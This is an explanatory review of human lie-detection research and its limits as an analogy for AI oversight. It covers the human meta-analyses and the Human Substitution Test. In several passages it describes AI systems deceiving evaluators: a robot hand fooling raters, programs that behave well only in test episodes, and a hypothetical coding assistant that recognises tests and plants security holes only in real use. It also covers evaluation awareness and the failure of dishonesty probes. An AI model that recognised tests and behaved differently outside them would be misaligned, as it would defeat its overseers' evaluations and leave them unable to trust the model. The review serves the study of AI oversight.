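# Limits of the analogy from human lie detection to AI oversight

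## The comparison between human lie detection and AI oversight

Psychologists who study lie detection ask how well one person can tell whether another is lying. In the usual experiment, some people, the senders, lie or tell the truth, and other people watch, listen or read and judge whether each statement is a lie or the truth. AI oversight is the work of checking that an AI system does what its developers and users want. Much of this work involves a similar judgment, because somebody has to decide whether to believe what an AI system says, for example in a report on its own work.

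*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 research documents covering 24,483 judges and found that people correctly classify 54% of statements as lies or truths, where guessing would give 50%. Judges differ little from one another, and police officers do about as well as everyone else. Because human liars regularly fool people who are just as clever as they are, some people infer that an AI system would not have to outsmart its overseers to deceive them, and that cleverer overseers would be little defence.

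People usually put the worry differently. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told CNN, in remarks that The Conversation reprinted, that if AI gets much smarter than people "it will be very good at manipulation". The two views are compatible, because Hinton treats great intelligence as enough for deception, while the inference is that deception doesn't require it. But if the inference is sound, Hinton's "if" is no reason to think overseers are safe until machines become smarter than they are.

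The inference bundles together four claims, which can fail separately.

- Claim 1: a deceiver need not be more intelligent than the evaluator, the person or AI that judges its honesty.
- Claim 2: given the same information, more intelligent evaluators detect little more.
- Claim 3: the outcome depends more on the sender or the message than on the evaluator.
- Claim 4: detection improves mainly through better evidence, not through closer scrutiny of behaviour.

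Claim 1 is the weakest of these claims and the safest. A single case of someone fooling an equally intelligent person would establish it, and psychology experiments have recorded thousands. A deceiver may not need intelligence at all. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) collects several cases. Some weeds have evolved to look like the crop they grow among, because farmers pull up the ones that don't. A simulated robot hand, trained on human ratings to grasp an object, learned to make it look to the raters as if it had grasped the object. In another experiment, researchers tried to keep self-copying programs from copying too fast by measuring their rate in certain test episodes, and the programs evolved to copy fast in every episode except those. This evidence makes Claim 1 almost undeniable, but it leaves open how often deception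 succeeds and how the odds change as the gap in intelligence grows.

Claim 2 matters more in practice, because it is the reason for thinking that better evaluators would not help. The human evidence for it covers a narrow range of intelligence. People probably differ far less in intelligence than small and large language models do, so finding no improvement with intelligence among people is weak evidence about evaluators outside the human range. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models were generally better at detecting other models' lies, though not with every increase in size.

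The words "given the same information" also matter, because a clever evaluator may know more to begin with, or may think to ask for the one document that settles the question. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, which looks back on a contest in AI lie detection, lists as one strength of an AI judge its ability to use its own knowledge as a proxy for what the suspect model knew. If the judge knows the capital of Australia, the suspect very likely knows it too, so a wrong answer looks more like a lie. An evaluator's intelligence could therefore raise detection through Claim 4 even if Claim 2 were exactly true.

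Claim 3 has different implications for AI. A psychologist can't change how believable human senders naturally are, but an AI developer builds the sender. If the outcome does depend mostly on the sender, the developer can train a different one. The risk is also greater than with a single gifted human liar, because a developer may run a model that is unusually believable when it lies in millions of conversations at once.

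*Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013) provides human evidence for Claim 4. Judges who were told about the senders' incentives to lie, and who also saw the senders' behaviour, were close to perfect at detecting lies. A second experiment ruled out the explanation that these particular senders were easy to read. One should not make too much of the size of the effect, because the researchers had devised an incentive that predicted lying, which gave the judges something close to an answer key. Still, the information about incentives allowed the judges to reach an accuracy that they could not have reached by only watching the senders.

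### Terms and measures

The evaluator and the overseer have different roles, which the inference tends to conflate. The overseer is the developer or institution that controls an AI system and chooses its evaluators, tests and tools. The 54% figure describes evaluators, and even an overseer of ordinary intelligence can hire better ones or give the existing ones better instruments. The subject model, the AI system whose honesty is in question, takes the place of the human sender.

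A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and presents as true. Some definitions also require an intention to deceive, but *How to Catch an AI Liar* notes that intention has no clear definition for language models. Even without that requirement, somebody still has to establish what the model believes in order to distinguish a lie from a mistake, such as a wrong date the model learned from its training data.

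Strategic deception means causing someone to hold a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A true but selective report can do this. Unintended deception is behaviour that misleads people but does not come from an aim to mislead them, as with the weeds and the robot hand. It is often hard to tell which kind an AI system is showing. Kovařík and colleagues hold that for testing purposes it is enough that a system behaves as if it reasoned strategically, however the behaviour came about. Their example is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars recognised an emissions test and switched the engine to a cleaner mode. The test failed even though only the engineers, and not the cars, had intentions.

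To score an evaluator one needs ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the facts or of what the speaker believed. In the laboratory this is easy, because the experimenter arranged who would lie. Bond and DePaulo's averages are 47% of lies and 61% of truths correctly classified. Applied to 100 lies and 100 truths, they give this table:

| | Evaluator says "lie" | Evaluator says "truth" | Total |
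|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 47 | 53 | 100 |
| Truths | 39 | 61 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here (47 + 61) / 200, or 54%. The true positive rate is the share of lies that the evaluator flags, 47%. The false positive rate is the share of truths that the evaluator flags as lies, 39%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on truths, (47% + 61%) / 2, which is also 54%. The base rate is the share of all statements that are lies, 100 / 200, or 50%. Many automatic detectors give a score instead of a verdict. Researchers often report the AUROC for these detectors, which is the chance that a detector scores a random lie above a random truth. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

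Accuracy and balanced accuracy agree in the table only because the base rate of lies is 50%, which experimenters usually choose but which is rare in real life. Suppose instead that 100 of 10,000 statements are lies. The same evaluator still catches 47 of them but also flags 3,861 honest statements, so only about one accusation in a hundred is correct. Plain accuracy nevertheless rises to about 61%. Someone who believed every statement would catch no lies and still reach 99% accuracy, but their balanced accuracy would be 50%, which is no better than chance.

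Judges with similar overall accuracy can also have opposite biases. Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* reports on 12 experiments in which AI systems judged human statements, with an accuracy of about 85.8% on lies and 19.5% on truths. Their balanced accuracy is just under 53%, close to the human figure. But people in these experiments tend to believe statements, while the AI systems judged about four in five true statements to be lies.

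### The Human Substitution Test

Writers on AI safety have compared AI systems with dishonest people before. In Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky used the term "Lance Armstrong problem" for the difficulty of telling whether an AI system is behaving well or only appears to be. Armstrong, the cyclist, seemed unusually clean during a crackdown on doping but turned out to have been running a sophisticated operation to conceal his drug use.

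On 10 July 2026, the game theorist Vojtěch Kovařík, lead author of the 2025 paper on AI testing, published *The Human Substitution Test as a Sanity Check for AI Evaluations* with a collaborator on the forum LessWrong. The post turns the comparison into a procedure for assessing any proposed check on an AI system. The procedure is to ask whether the check would still work if the system were replaced by a competent, strategic human who knew that a check might come and had their own agenda.

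The post applies this to four increasingly difficult cases. A translation exam works for both a person and an AI, since neither has a reason to hide the skill. A review of an adviser's past work gives some information, though advisers who know when reviews happen behave best at those times. Employers have no direct test of whether an employee will steal when nobody is looking, so they install cameras, divide duties and audit the books. Societies hardly attempt to test whether a person is safe to trust with great power, and instead rely on constitutions, term limits and independent oversight. An earlier draft, Limits of Evaluation's *The Human Substitution Test as a Terminal Diagnosis for AI Evaluations*, lists possible substitutes for such tests of AI: continued monitoring, institutional checks and balances, incident reporting, and designing systems from the start so that others can evaluate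 them.

Two objections concern the human side of the comparison. One reader replied that people do rely on judgements of honesty, as when a doctoral adviser who has known a student for years stops checking the student's results. Kovařík granted that track records count but answered that there is still no honesty exam comparable to a driving test. He raised the other objection himself, suspecting that screening political candidates for basic numeracy and certain dark personality traits would do some good, even if the screening were noisy. If so, the absence of a test does not show that the test would fail. Societies leave some tests unused because they are intrusive or because nobody can agree on who should set them.

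The paper calls its result a lower bound on the difficulty of the problem. It does not claim that AI systems resemble people, or that any particular system will misbehave. If a check would fail against a strategic human, according to the paper, "it currently works for AI only because the AI isn't capable enough". The reasoning applies once a system can anticipate that it might be evaluated, may have objectives that differ from the evaluator's, and can adjust its behaviour in response.

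Kovařík and colleagues had already calculated how the value of test results changes when a system can recognise tests and behave well in them. A company might run a coding assistant through 1,000 tests before using it, starting from a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it would plant security holes in the code. If a misaligned assistant did this at random in 1% of tasks, it would pass all the tests with a probability of 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004, so a clean record would cut the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that recognises tests and behaves well in them is certain to pass, so a clean record provides no evidence either way and the odds stay even.

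The post also lists reasons why evaluating AI may be easier than evaluating humans. Researchers can inspect a model's internal workings (interpretability) more fully than any brain scan allows with a person. They can repeat a test many times, or change one detail between runs, without the model remembering earlier runs. They can limit the information a model has about its situation. They may also do things to a model that law or ethics would forbid with a person, such as lying to it or disabling parts of it. Kovařík cautions that training data describes common tests, so models may expect tests in general even with no memory of a particular one, and that researchers would have less ethical freedom if AI systems turned out to have moral status.

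Other differences make AI oversight harder. A capable AI may be a better strategist than a person and may respond to cues a person would miss, such as statistical patterns in the test questions or inconsistent metadata. Separate instances of one model might coordinate through traces they leave in a shared environment, even if the overseer wipes their memories. Realistic tests also take a lot of work to build, because valuable work involves long conversation histories, connected tools and large databases, all of which the tester has to fake convincingly.

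In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that the internal signal separating tests from real use grew with model size along a regular curve. A model can have this signal without acting on it, but OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural tests on current models.

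### Where the lower bound fails

The phrase "lower bound" sits awkwardly beside a list of reasons why the AI case might be easier. A lower bound is a value that the true one cannot fall below, and each entry on that list is a way for the difficulty to fall below the human level. The argument needs a premise that the post does not state. Written out, it seems to go as follows:

1. A strategic human could defeat the check.
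2. A sufficiently capable AI could do whatever the strategic human did.
3. The overseer has no means against the AI that it lacks against the human.
4. Therefore a sufficiently capable AI could defeat the check.

Premise 3 is true of some checks. An evaluator who reads a model's answers and forms an impression of its honesty is in much the same position as a judge in a psychology experiment, so the bound holds. But it fails when the overseer has a working tool that has no equivalent for detecting lies in humans.

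Control of information is one such tool, and the coding assistant shows how much it can matter. If the company can make its tests indistinguishable from real work, the assistant has to treat the two alike. If it plants a hole in any given task with probability *p*, and the tests catch every hole, the expected number of holes in real use is 10,000 × *p* × (1 − *p*)^1000. No value of *p* brings this above about 3.7, because an assistant that cheats more often rarely passes the tests. An equally clever assistant that can tell tests from real work plants 10,000 holes. No company can hide the difference from human employees for long, because they remember last month's audit and know what day it is. It is an open question whether anyone can hide it from a highly capable AI, and the findings on evaluation awareness are evidence against it.

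Overseers can also intervene on the model itself. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a language model trained to add type hints, which are optional annotations in Python code, when it detected a test and to leave them out more often in ordinary use. The researchers then added a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers, to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. This made the model behave during tests as it would in ordinary use. They had derived the vector from the model before the extra training, so the method did not depend on having studied the trained habit. The human equivalent would be to temporarily remove an employee's suspicion of being watched. Because type hints are harmless and the researchers had trained the habit themselves, the result shows that this kind of steering is possible, but not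 that it would work against a capable strategic deceiver.

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes another possible method, in which the overseer writes the model's answer for it. The overseer asks whether the model answered everything as the user would expect if fully informed, fills in "yes" as the model's reply, and checks whether that "yes" registers internally as a lie. A person can refuse a question or prepare an answer to it, but the model can't choose its words here. It is still unsettled whether the method is practical.

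Kovařík notes that the substitution can be applied to tests that would be illegal to perform on people, since it is only a thought experiment, and he could reply that the same presumably holds for impossible tests. We could then imagine a strategic human whose memory the examiner can wipe and whose brain the examiner can read and adjust. The weakness of this reply is that it is hard to say whether the check would work on such a person. The substitution is persuasive because everyone has long experience of exams, audits and polygraphs and knows roughly how people get round them. Nobody has experience of the imagined examiner, so the thought experiment can't tell us whether the check would work.

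The paper's position on this point seems to have changed between draft and publication. The draft called it an open question whether interpretability would do better than lie detectors and surveillance had done with people, and added that their record was not encouraging. The published version keeps the doubts but says interpretability makes AI evaluations vastly more effective than they would otherwise be.

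Tools for detecting dishonesty in AI models have had mixed results so far. EleutherAI tested five linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property such as dishonesty from a model's activations. The probes worked fairly well within single scenarios, but each gave significantly inverted results on at least one unfamiliar dataset. *Did You Lie?* identifies a deeper problem, which is that researchers have no examples of highly capable, strategically deceptive models and so can only test their detectors on other cases. If a probe fails on such a model, the overseer is no better off than the comparison with human lie detection suggests.

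The unstated premise also affects the 54% figure. Bond and DePaulo reviewed only studies in which judges briefly encountered a stranger. They left out studies in which judges used a polygraph or other physiological device, had training in detecting deception, or already knew the person they were judging. These limits were sensible for a review of unaided human judgement, but they exclude most of what an AI overseer would want to use.

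## Laboratory studies of people judging strangers

In the standard experiment, senders speak on film, for example about their opinions or something they have just seen or done, and judges watch the clips afterwards. Senders and judges are usually college students. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, pooled 153 groups of senders, and in the median study 88 judges assessed 16 senders. Typically, about half the clips are lies. The judges can't ask questions or look anything up, and a sender who fails to convince them loses little or nothing.

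This design gives the researcher reliable ground truth, but it removes most of what people use to catch lies in ordinary life. A judge has only a stranger's words, voice and face to go on. Bond and DePaulo's 54% average accuracy comes from judges in this position. Judges were more accurate with lies they could hear than with lies they could only see. Judges' overall advantage over chance is small but real. It is about 0.40 standard deviations of judges' scores, which is around the 60th percentile of effects meta-analysed in social psychology.

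The judges correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. This gap reflects truth bias, the tendency to believe more statements than one doubts, whether or not they are true. If half the statements were lies, the judges believed 57% of all statements. They believed 53% of lies, only eight percentage points below the rate for truths. Bond and DePaulo also found that people regard those they are interacting with as honest. Outside the laboratory, truth bias does little harm as long as most statements are true, but in these experiments it makes judges miss more than half of the lies.

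### How much judges differ in ability

A group that averages 54% could include a few excellent judges among many poor ones. Bond and DePaulo looked for such judges in a second meta-analysis, *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), which covered 247 samples. But luck also produces high scores. If 100 people each guess at 20 clips, about two of them will get at least 15 right, and a researcher who looked only at the scores might mistake those two for gifted lie detectors.

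To separate ability from luck, Bond and DePaulo used the fact that luck matters less in a longer test. Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, applied the same method to new data. It goes roughly as follows:

1. For each sample, calculate the standard deviation of the judges' scores, which is a measure of how widely they spread.
2. Note how many clips, *n*, each judge saw. The spread due to luck shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. People who only guess have a standard deviation of 50/√*n* percentage points, which is 14.4 points for 12 clips and 5 points for 100.
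3. Fit a straight line through all the samples, relating the observed spread to 1/√*n*.
4. Extend the line to the point where 1/√*n* is zero. This represents an endless test, in which luck would average out, so any spread that remains is real.

Law and colleagues used the fitted line to predict the spread in their own two experiments. Working back from their predictions gives a line of about 0.8 + 45.7/√*n* for judges' accuracy, where *n* is the number of clips. The predicted spread is 14 points with 12 clips and falls toward 0.8 points as the number of clips grows.

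Bond and DePaulo did the same for three other quantities. The table gives the corrected standard deviations and coefficient alpha, a measure of consistency that Law and colleagues report from the same meta-analysis. Alpha is high when people who score high on some items also score high on others, and researchers usually want at least 0.70.

| Quantity | What it measures | Corrected standard deviation, in percentage points | Alpha |
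|---|---|---|---|
| Judge ability | Share of statements a judge classifies correctly | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Judge credulity | Share of statements a judge believes | 5.13 | 0.43 |
| Sender detectability | Share of judges who classify a sender correctly | 5.49 | 0.67 |
| Sender credibility | Share of judges who believe a sender | 11.58 | 0.75 |

If real ability follows a bell curve around 54% with a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, about 95% of people have a true accuracy between 52.4% and 55.6%. Almost everyone would then be slightly better than chance, and nobody would be good at detecting lies. The best judges scored 75.7%, slightly below the 76.4% expected if judges differed only by luck. Skilled judges should do well on both lies and truths, but the correlation between accuracy on the two was slightly negative, at −0.09. Bias would produce this pattern, since a suspicious judge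 catches more lies but also rejects more truths.

This result limits how much intelligence could matter, even if no one has measured its effect. If intelligence explained all of the real difference between judges, someone three standard deviations above average in intelligence, or about one person in 740, would classify only 2.4 percentage points more statements correctly than the average person. The estimated spread of 0.80 percentage points is somewhat uncertain because it extrapolates from short tests to an infinitely long one. But if the true spread were three times as large, 95% of judges would still classify between about 49% and 59% of statements correctly.

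### Whether the sender or the message matters

The 2008 figures appear to support Claim 3, that the outcome depends more on the sender or the message than on the evaluator. Senders differed in credibility about 14 times as much as judges differed in ability. However, earlier studies had not separated senders from their messages. If judges see only one clip of each sender, researchers cannot tell whether the person or the statement was convincing.

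Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2023), in *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, separated the effect of the sender from that of the individual message by using several statements from each sender. Young (2023), in *Are some people better liars, or are some lies more convincing?*, describes the design. Eighty students and staff at Miami University each made four statements on video. They first told the truth, speaking well of someone they liked and badly of someone they disliked, and then lied, speaking badly of the person they liked and well of the person they disliked. Almost 3,000 judges each watched 16 statements, giving more than 45,000 judgements.

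Overall, judges were right 51% of the time. Which statement a judge heard helped predict whether the judge was right, explaining 21% of the variation in accuracy. Differences between judges explained less than 0.01%, and differences between speakers explained none.

Whether the message was true or false accounted for 16.8 of those 21 percentage points. Judges were right about 71% of truths and 31% of lies, each 20 points from the average of 51%, and a gap of that size produces about 16% of the variance by itself (0.20² divided by 0.51 × 0.49). The gap comes from truth bias, a habit of the judges. It doesn't appear under judges in the analysis because that heading covers only differences between them. The other features of individual messages explain only about 4% of the variation.

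The absence of a sender effect on accuracy is also compatible with some people being better liars. A sincere-looking person is easy to judge correctly when telling the truth but hard when lying, and these effects can cancel out in the person's average. Volz and colleagues found that individual senders' lies and truths differed in how detectable they were, as this explanation predicts. Young reports that some speakers were more likely to be believed whatever they said, but the effect was very small. The speakers were all young adults, many of them psychology students, so they may have varied too little in attractiveness and social skill to show a larger effect.

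Claim 3 therefore needs amending. Messages account for more of the variation in accuracy than evaluators do, but largely because evaluators share a bias, and there is little evidence that some senders are generally easier to judge than others. The title of Law and colleagues' paper attributes the difference to the deceiver, but their first experiment used 12 clips from 10 senders, only one of whom both lied and told the truth, so it can't separate the effect of the deceiver from the effect of what was said. If AI systems resemble human senders in this respect, an overseer who has detected one of a model's lies has little reason to expect the next to be as easy to detect.

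Differences between judges accounted for 12% of the variation in whether a statement was called a lie or the truth, and for 46% of the variation in confidence. But confident judges were generally no more accurate, so choosing evaluators by their confidence would not make oversight more accurate. Choosing them by how readily they suspect a lie would change which mistakes they made.

### Direct tests of intelligence

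People differ little in their ability to detect lies, so intelligence can explain little, and direct tests have mostly found no relationship between the two. A meta-analysis of 108 studies with 16,537 subjects found that accuracy was not significantly related to education, experience, age, gender or confidence. Detectives, judges and psychologists did no better than students. However, education is only a rough proxy for intelligence, and investigators may learn little from years of experience if nobody tells them which of their verdicts were wrong.

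Other psychologists measured intelligence itself and had the same participants both lie and judge in a competitive game. They found no relationship between intelligence and the ability to lie or to detect lies. However, people who were good at detecting lies were also good at making statements that others found hard to classify. This is some evidence against the view that judges hardly differ in ability, since a purely random score should not correlate with anything. But in another experiment, in which participants judged one another in a round robin, the data did not support a general ability for deception, and senders varied more than judges did.

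In their first experiment, Law and colleagues gave Australian psychology students four intelligence tests, covering general knowledge, vocabulary, abstract patterns and verbal analogies. The students also judged clips of people speaking German, a language they did not understand, because the researchers hoped that taking away the words would bring out differences in people's ability to read voices and faces. Accuracy was 45%, slightly below chance, and no intelligence test correlated significantly with it.

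This null result is weak evidence on its own. The accuracy scores had an alpha of only 0.15, so they were mostly noise. Even if the true correlation between intelligence and ability were 0.5, unreliability in both measures would reduce it to about 0.16, which a study of 123 people would probably miss. First-year psychology students also cover a narrow range of intelligence. And since they couldn't follow the words, they couldn't notice an implausible story or a contradiction, which is where one would most expect intelligence to help. A second experiment used native German speakers, who reached 56% accuracy, but only 46 of them took the other tests. The 2008 estimate of the spread between judges is better evidence for Claim 2 than any of these correlations, because it corrects for noise and applies to every trait a judge might have.

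Intelligence might still help the sender. In *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* (2023), Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues asked 400 Polish adults to argue for and against their real opinions on divisive topics. Each participant made one true and one false statement aloud, without preparation, and one of each in writing. Three people then judged whether each statement was true, reading transcripts of the spoken ones. The researchers measured fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, with a standard test in which people complete visual patterns.

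Participants with higher scores told more believable lies aloud, but the scores explained only about 3% of the variation. Tests of working memory, verbal fluency and switching between tasks explained no more of it. The researchers found no relationship for written lies, and they suggest that time to plan and edit removes the advantage of quick thinking. This is plausible, but they analysed speech and writing separately, and finding an effect in only one doesn't establish that the two differ. They also cite an earlier study of 55 people that found no relationship between intelligence and successful lying.

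Readers in the Polish study tended to believe statements that were longer, more abstract and more complex. If intelligent people talk this way, readers may believe them more often when they are honest too, so the result may not be specific to lying. Either way, the effect is far too small to suggest that a liar must outthink the audience, which fits Claim 1. It also gives only slight support to the idea that greater intelligence makes a sender much more dangerous, at least within the human range.

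The researchers also report that their raters showed no truth bias, and suggest this was because the raters knew that half the statements were false. But by the paper's count, 1,874 of 3,468 verdicts (54%) were "true". Knowing the base rate may have weakened the bias, but it doesn't seem to have removed it.

### Why judges fail

Psychologists have offered two explanations for poor lie detection. Judges may look for the wrong signs, in which case they could learn the right ones, or liars may behave so much like honest people that no sign is very informative. Survey results seem to support the first explanation. In 51 of 58 countries, the belief people mentioned most often was that liars avoid eye contact, but a meta-analysis of 158 possible cues found that looking away is not a valid sign of lying.

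Hartwig and Bond compared what judges say they look for with what actually sways them. They collected correlations between 66 cues and judges' verdicts. Looking away had some influence, but 30 other cues had more. Judges were more suspicious of people who seemed ambivalent or whose stories were implausible or short on detail, and liars' stories do tend to be less plausible and less detailed. For the 57 cues with enough data on both sides, the correlation between how strongly a cue indicated lying and how strongly it influenced judges was 0.59, rising to 0.72 among studies that measured both in the same people being judged. People's instincts about lying are therefore better than their stated beliefs.

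Apparent incompetence was a notable exception. It had the strongest correlation of any cue with being taken for a liar (0.59), but in the three studies that measured competence, it was almost unrelated to actual lying (−0.02). Those studies covered only 90 senders, so the second figure is uncertain. If it is right, an AI system that writes fluently and seems to know its subject would gain credibility from its style whether or not its statements were true.

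To find out what limits accuracy, Hartwig and Bond used a lens model, in which a judge sees the truth only through a set of imperfect cues. It expresses accuracy, the correlation between verdicts and the truth, as the product of three numbers:

accuracy = cue validity × predictability of verdicts × matching

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

Cue validity is how well a statistical formula can predict lying from the senders' behaviour. The predictability of verdicts is how well a second formula can predict the judges' verdicts from the same behaviour, and it falls if judges are inconsistent or respond to things nobody recorded. Matching is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, so a high value means judges weigh the cues much as they should.

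Matching is the highest of the three numbers, so judges lose little by relying on the wrong cues. The main limit is cue validity. In a review of human judgements about other matters, cues predicted the right answer with an average correlation of 0.80, and judges reached an accuracy of 0.56. The weakness of cues to deception would also explain why training people to recognise the signs of lying has helped little. One experiment found slight improvement after bogus training in cues unrelated to deception, which suggests that any benefit came from the judges paying more attention.

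The figure of 0.93 for matching is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond could not measure it directly. They instead divided the known accuracy by the other two numbers, which assumes that what the cues leave unexplained about lying is unrelated to what they leave unexplained about verdicts. If the two were slightly related, as is typical in other kinds of judgement, matching would be between 0.73 and 0.86. Cue validity would still limit accuracy by far the most.

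The formula also gives a rough estimate of the best accuracy possible with these cues. A judge who weighted them perfectly and consistently would reach an accuracy of 0.36 instead of 0.21. If the cue scores of liars and honest people follow two bell curves of equal width, and half the statements are lies, this corresponds to about 65% correct. A better evaluator could therefore do somewhat better than human judges, but would still be wrong about a third of the time.

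Because the three numbers multiply, poor cues also shrink the differences between judges. Suppose a careful judge's last two numbers multiply to 0.9 and a careless judge's to 0.5. With a cue validity of 0.36, their accuracies are 0.32 and 0.18. With a cue validity of 0.80, as for other kinds of judgement, they would be 0.72 and 0.40, more than doubling the gap. The small differences between judges in these experiments therefore don't show that judges would differ as little with better information. Human studies that give judges evidence or let them question the sender change the cue validity.

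Weak cues can't fully explain why real judges hardly differ in accuracy, because the careful judge in this example still does noticeably better than the careless one. Real judges must also use the cues in much the same way. The large differences in sender credibility support this, since some senders can be widely believed and others widely doubted only if judges tend to agree on who seems honest. Intelligent people may share everyone else's instincts. An evaluator with different instincts might do better or worse with the same clips. AI evaluators are a better test of this because they vary far more in ability than people do.

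Behaviour may reveal more than the 0.36 figure suggests, because that figure covers only the cues that researchers thought to record, combined in fairly simple formulas. A cleverer evaluator might notice patterns that they missed. Cue validity also varied a good deal between groups of senders, with the middle half of the estimates running from 0.24 to 0.65. The human evidence supports Claim 2 for ordinary adults watching short clips of strangers, where even an ideal user of the known cues would gain only moderately. The support is much weaker where the evaluator has more information.

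### Low stakes

A common objection to these experiments is that the liars have little at stake. A suspect facing prison has more to fear than a student pretending to dislike a friend. If that fear shows, laboratory studies underestimate how well people detect serious lies. Liars do seem slightly more tense than honest people, with higher voices and wider pupils, which gives the objection some support. But fidgeting, blushing and stumbling over words have no consistent connection with lying.

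Bond and DePaulo found that people appear more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed. Innocent suspects are also desperate to be believed, so they may look more deceptive too. If motivation made liars and honest people look ten points more suspicious, judges who had caught 47% of lies and accepted 61% of truths would catch 57% of lies and accept 51% of truths. Their accuracy would still be 54%, but they would accuse more innocent people. Law and colleagues report that in the 2008 meta-analysis, judges also did not differ in ability, whether or not a study offered senders a prize for success.

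Researchers can offer volunteers a prize, but they can't ethically threaten them with prison, where the stakes would be much higher. Real criminal cases have those stakes, but it is often impossible to be certain who lied. The evidence therefore counts against the simple view that motivation makes liars easier to detect, but it doesn't settle how well people would detect lies told under extreme pressure.

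Hartwig and Bond raise a different concern that the results for motivated senders do not answer. In most experiments, liars run no risk that anyone will challenge the details of their story or disprove it with outside information. Liars who face that risk have to keep the story consistent with facts the judge may already know, which is difficult however calm they are. The same concern applies to experiments on AI, because a false report can contradict the record whether or not the system that wrote it has anything like fear.

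## Human studies with evidence, questioning or bodily measurement

In experiments where liars risk being challenged or disproved, judges have often done much better than the 54% accuracy typical of people judging strangers. How much these gains mean depends on what the researchers told the judges and whom they compared the judges with.

### Background knowledge

Blair, Levine and Shaw (2010), in *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy*, gave some judges information about the senders' situation and withheld it from others. Five samples of students, with 25 to 127 people in each, and one sample of 42 experts took part. Judges with this information were right 75% of the time on average, compared with 57% for the control groups.

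Reid's *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010) quotes the paper's conclusion that nonverbal behaviour stayed constant across conditions in all but one of the studies, because only the background information varied. The extra 18 percentage points therefore can't come from better reading of faces. Reid, which teaches an interrogation method called the Reid Technique, presents the result as support for its advice to read a suspect's behaviour together with the facts of the case. But the result supports only the part of that advice about the facts.

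In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, Levine (2022) explains the effect by distinguishing cues from content. A cue is a behaviour that someone can count or time, such as the number of details in a story. Content is what the details mean, and judging it takes knowledge. Levine's example is an article reporting that people detected lies with 36% accuracy. Any reader can see that this is poor, but a reader who knows the field has reason to doubt the article, because the figure is three standard deviations below the usual result and few known mechanisms push accuracy below chance. Levine advises interviewers to ignore demeanour and to investigate beforehand, so that they know what to ask and can check the answers.

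Levine also criticises the lens model that Hartwig and Bond used to estimate how informative behaviour is. Cues tend to occur together, and he argues that treating them as independent can produce spurious results. This is a reason to trust the exact estimates less, but not to think that behaviour is more informative than they suggest. Levine himself doubts that cues are much use in individual cases.

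### Questioning

According to *Active Deception Detection*, merely interacting with the person being judged, or asking them questions, produces results similar to passive watching. Accuracy depends on which questions people ask. *Diagnostic Utility*, by Levine, Blair and Clare, reports six experiments in which subtle differences in questioning moved accuracy predictably above or below chance. In the first three, useful questions brought both students and experienced judges above 70%. In the fourth and fifth, with federal personnel, questioning made the judgements worse. A question could do this if it made honest people hesitate and gave liars an easy answer.

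Buckley and Fränz (2016), in *Deception Detection*, repeated the last of these experiments with international military officers at the US Naval Postgraduate School. The officers were more accurate when the recorded interviews included more questions about content and context. Officers the researchers classed as non-experts did better than the experts. This was a student project with a modest sample, but it is some evidence that the benefit of good questions extends beyond American undergraduates.

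*Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) reports the highest accuracy. Jarrett (2014) describes the design in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*. Thirty-three students took a difficult quiz for cash prizes, each with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. When the researcher left the room, the students could look at the answers, and four did. An expert interrogator then interviewed each student for about four minutes, asking how they had known the answers, how someone might cheat, and what their partner would say when interviewed next. All four cheaters confessed, and the expert classified all 33 students correctly.

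In a second experiment, five US federal agents conducted 89 interviews. A student or partner had cheated in 40 of them. In 97.8% of the interviews, the agents correctly judged whether cheating had occurred. The researchers also showed recordings to students with no expertise, who reached 79.1% accuracy with the first set of interviews and 93.6% with a sample of the second.

Most of this accuracy came from confessions. The agents obtained confessions in 34 of the 40 cases of cheating, and nobody confessed falsely. Someone who concluded that there had been cheating only when there was a confession would have been right in 83 of the 89 interviews, or 93.3%, almost exactly the student viewers' accuracy. The agents were right in 87. If they believed every confession, they recognised at least four of the six cases of cheating without a confession. They therefore seem to have learned something beyond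 the confessions, but six cases are too few to say how much.

Cheating in a quiz is also unusually easy to admit. The interviewer in the first experiment told students that cheating for money was less serious than trying to sabotage the study. A suspect facing prison has a much stronger reason not to confess. Levine and colleagues accept this limit and say that the method needs a situation "where the solicitation of honesty is a viable strategy". Putting pressure on more stubborn suspects could also make innocent people confess. Nobody did so in the 78 interviews where there had been no cheating, but that result is compatible with a false confession rate of almost 4%. The experiments also had no comparison group of untrained interviewers, so they can't show how much of the result was due to the experts' skill.

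### Holding evidence back

Suppose a wallet is missing from a briefcase, and the police have found a suspect's fingerprints on the briefcase. If the interviewer mentions the fingerprints at the start, a thief can invent an innocent reason for having touched it. If the interviewer instead asks for a full account first, the thief may deny having been near the briefcase, while an innocent person who had moved it would probably say so. The interviewer can then compare the account with the evidence, which is a much better guide to whether the suspect is lying than the suspect's manner.

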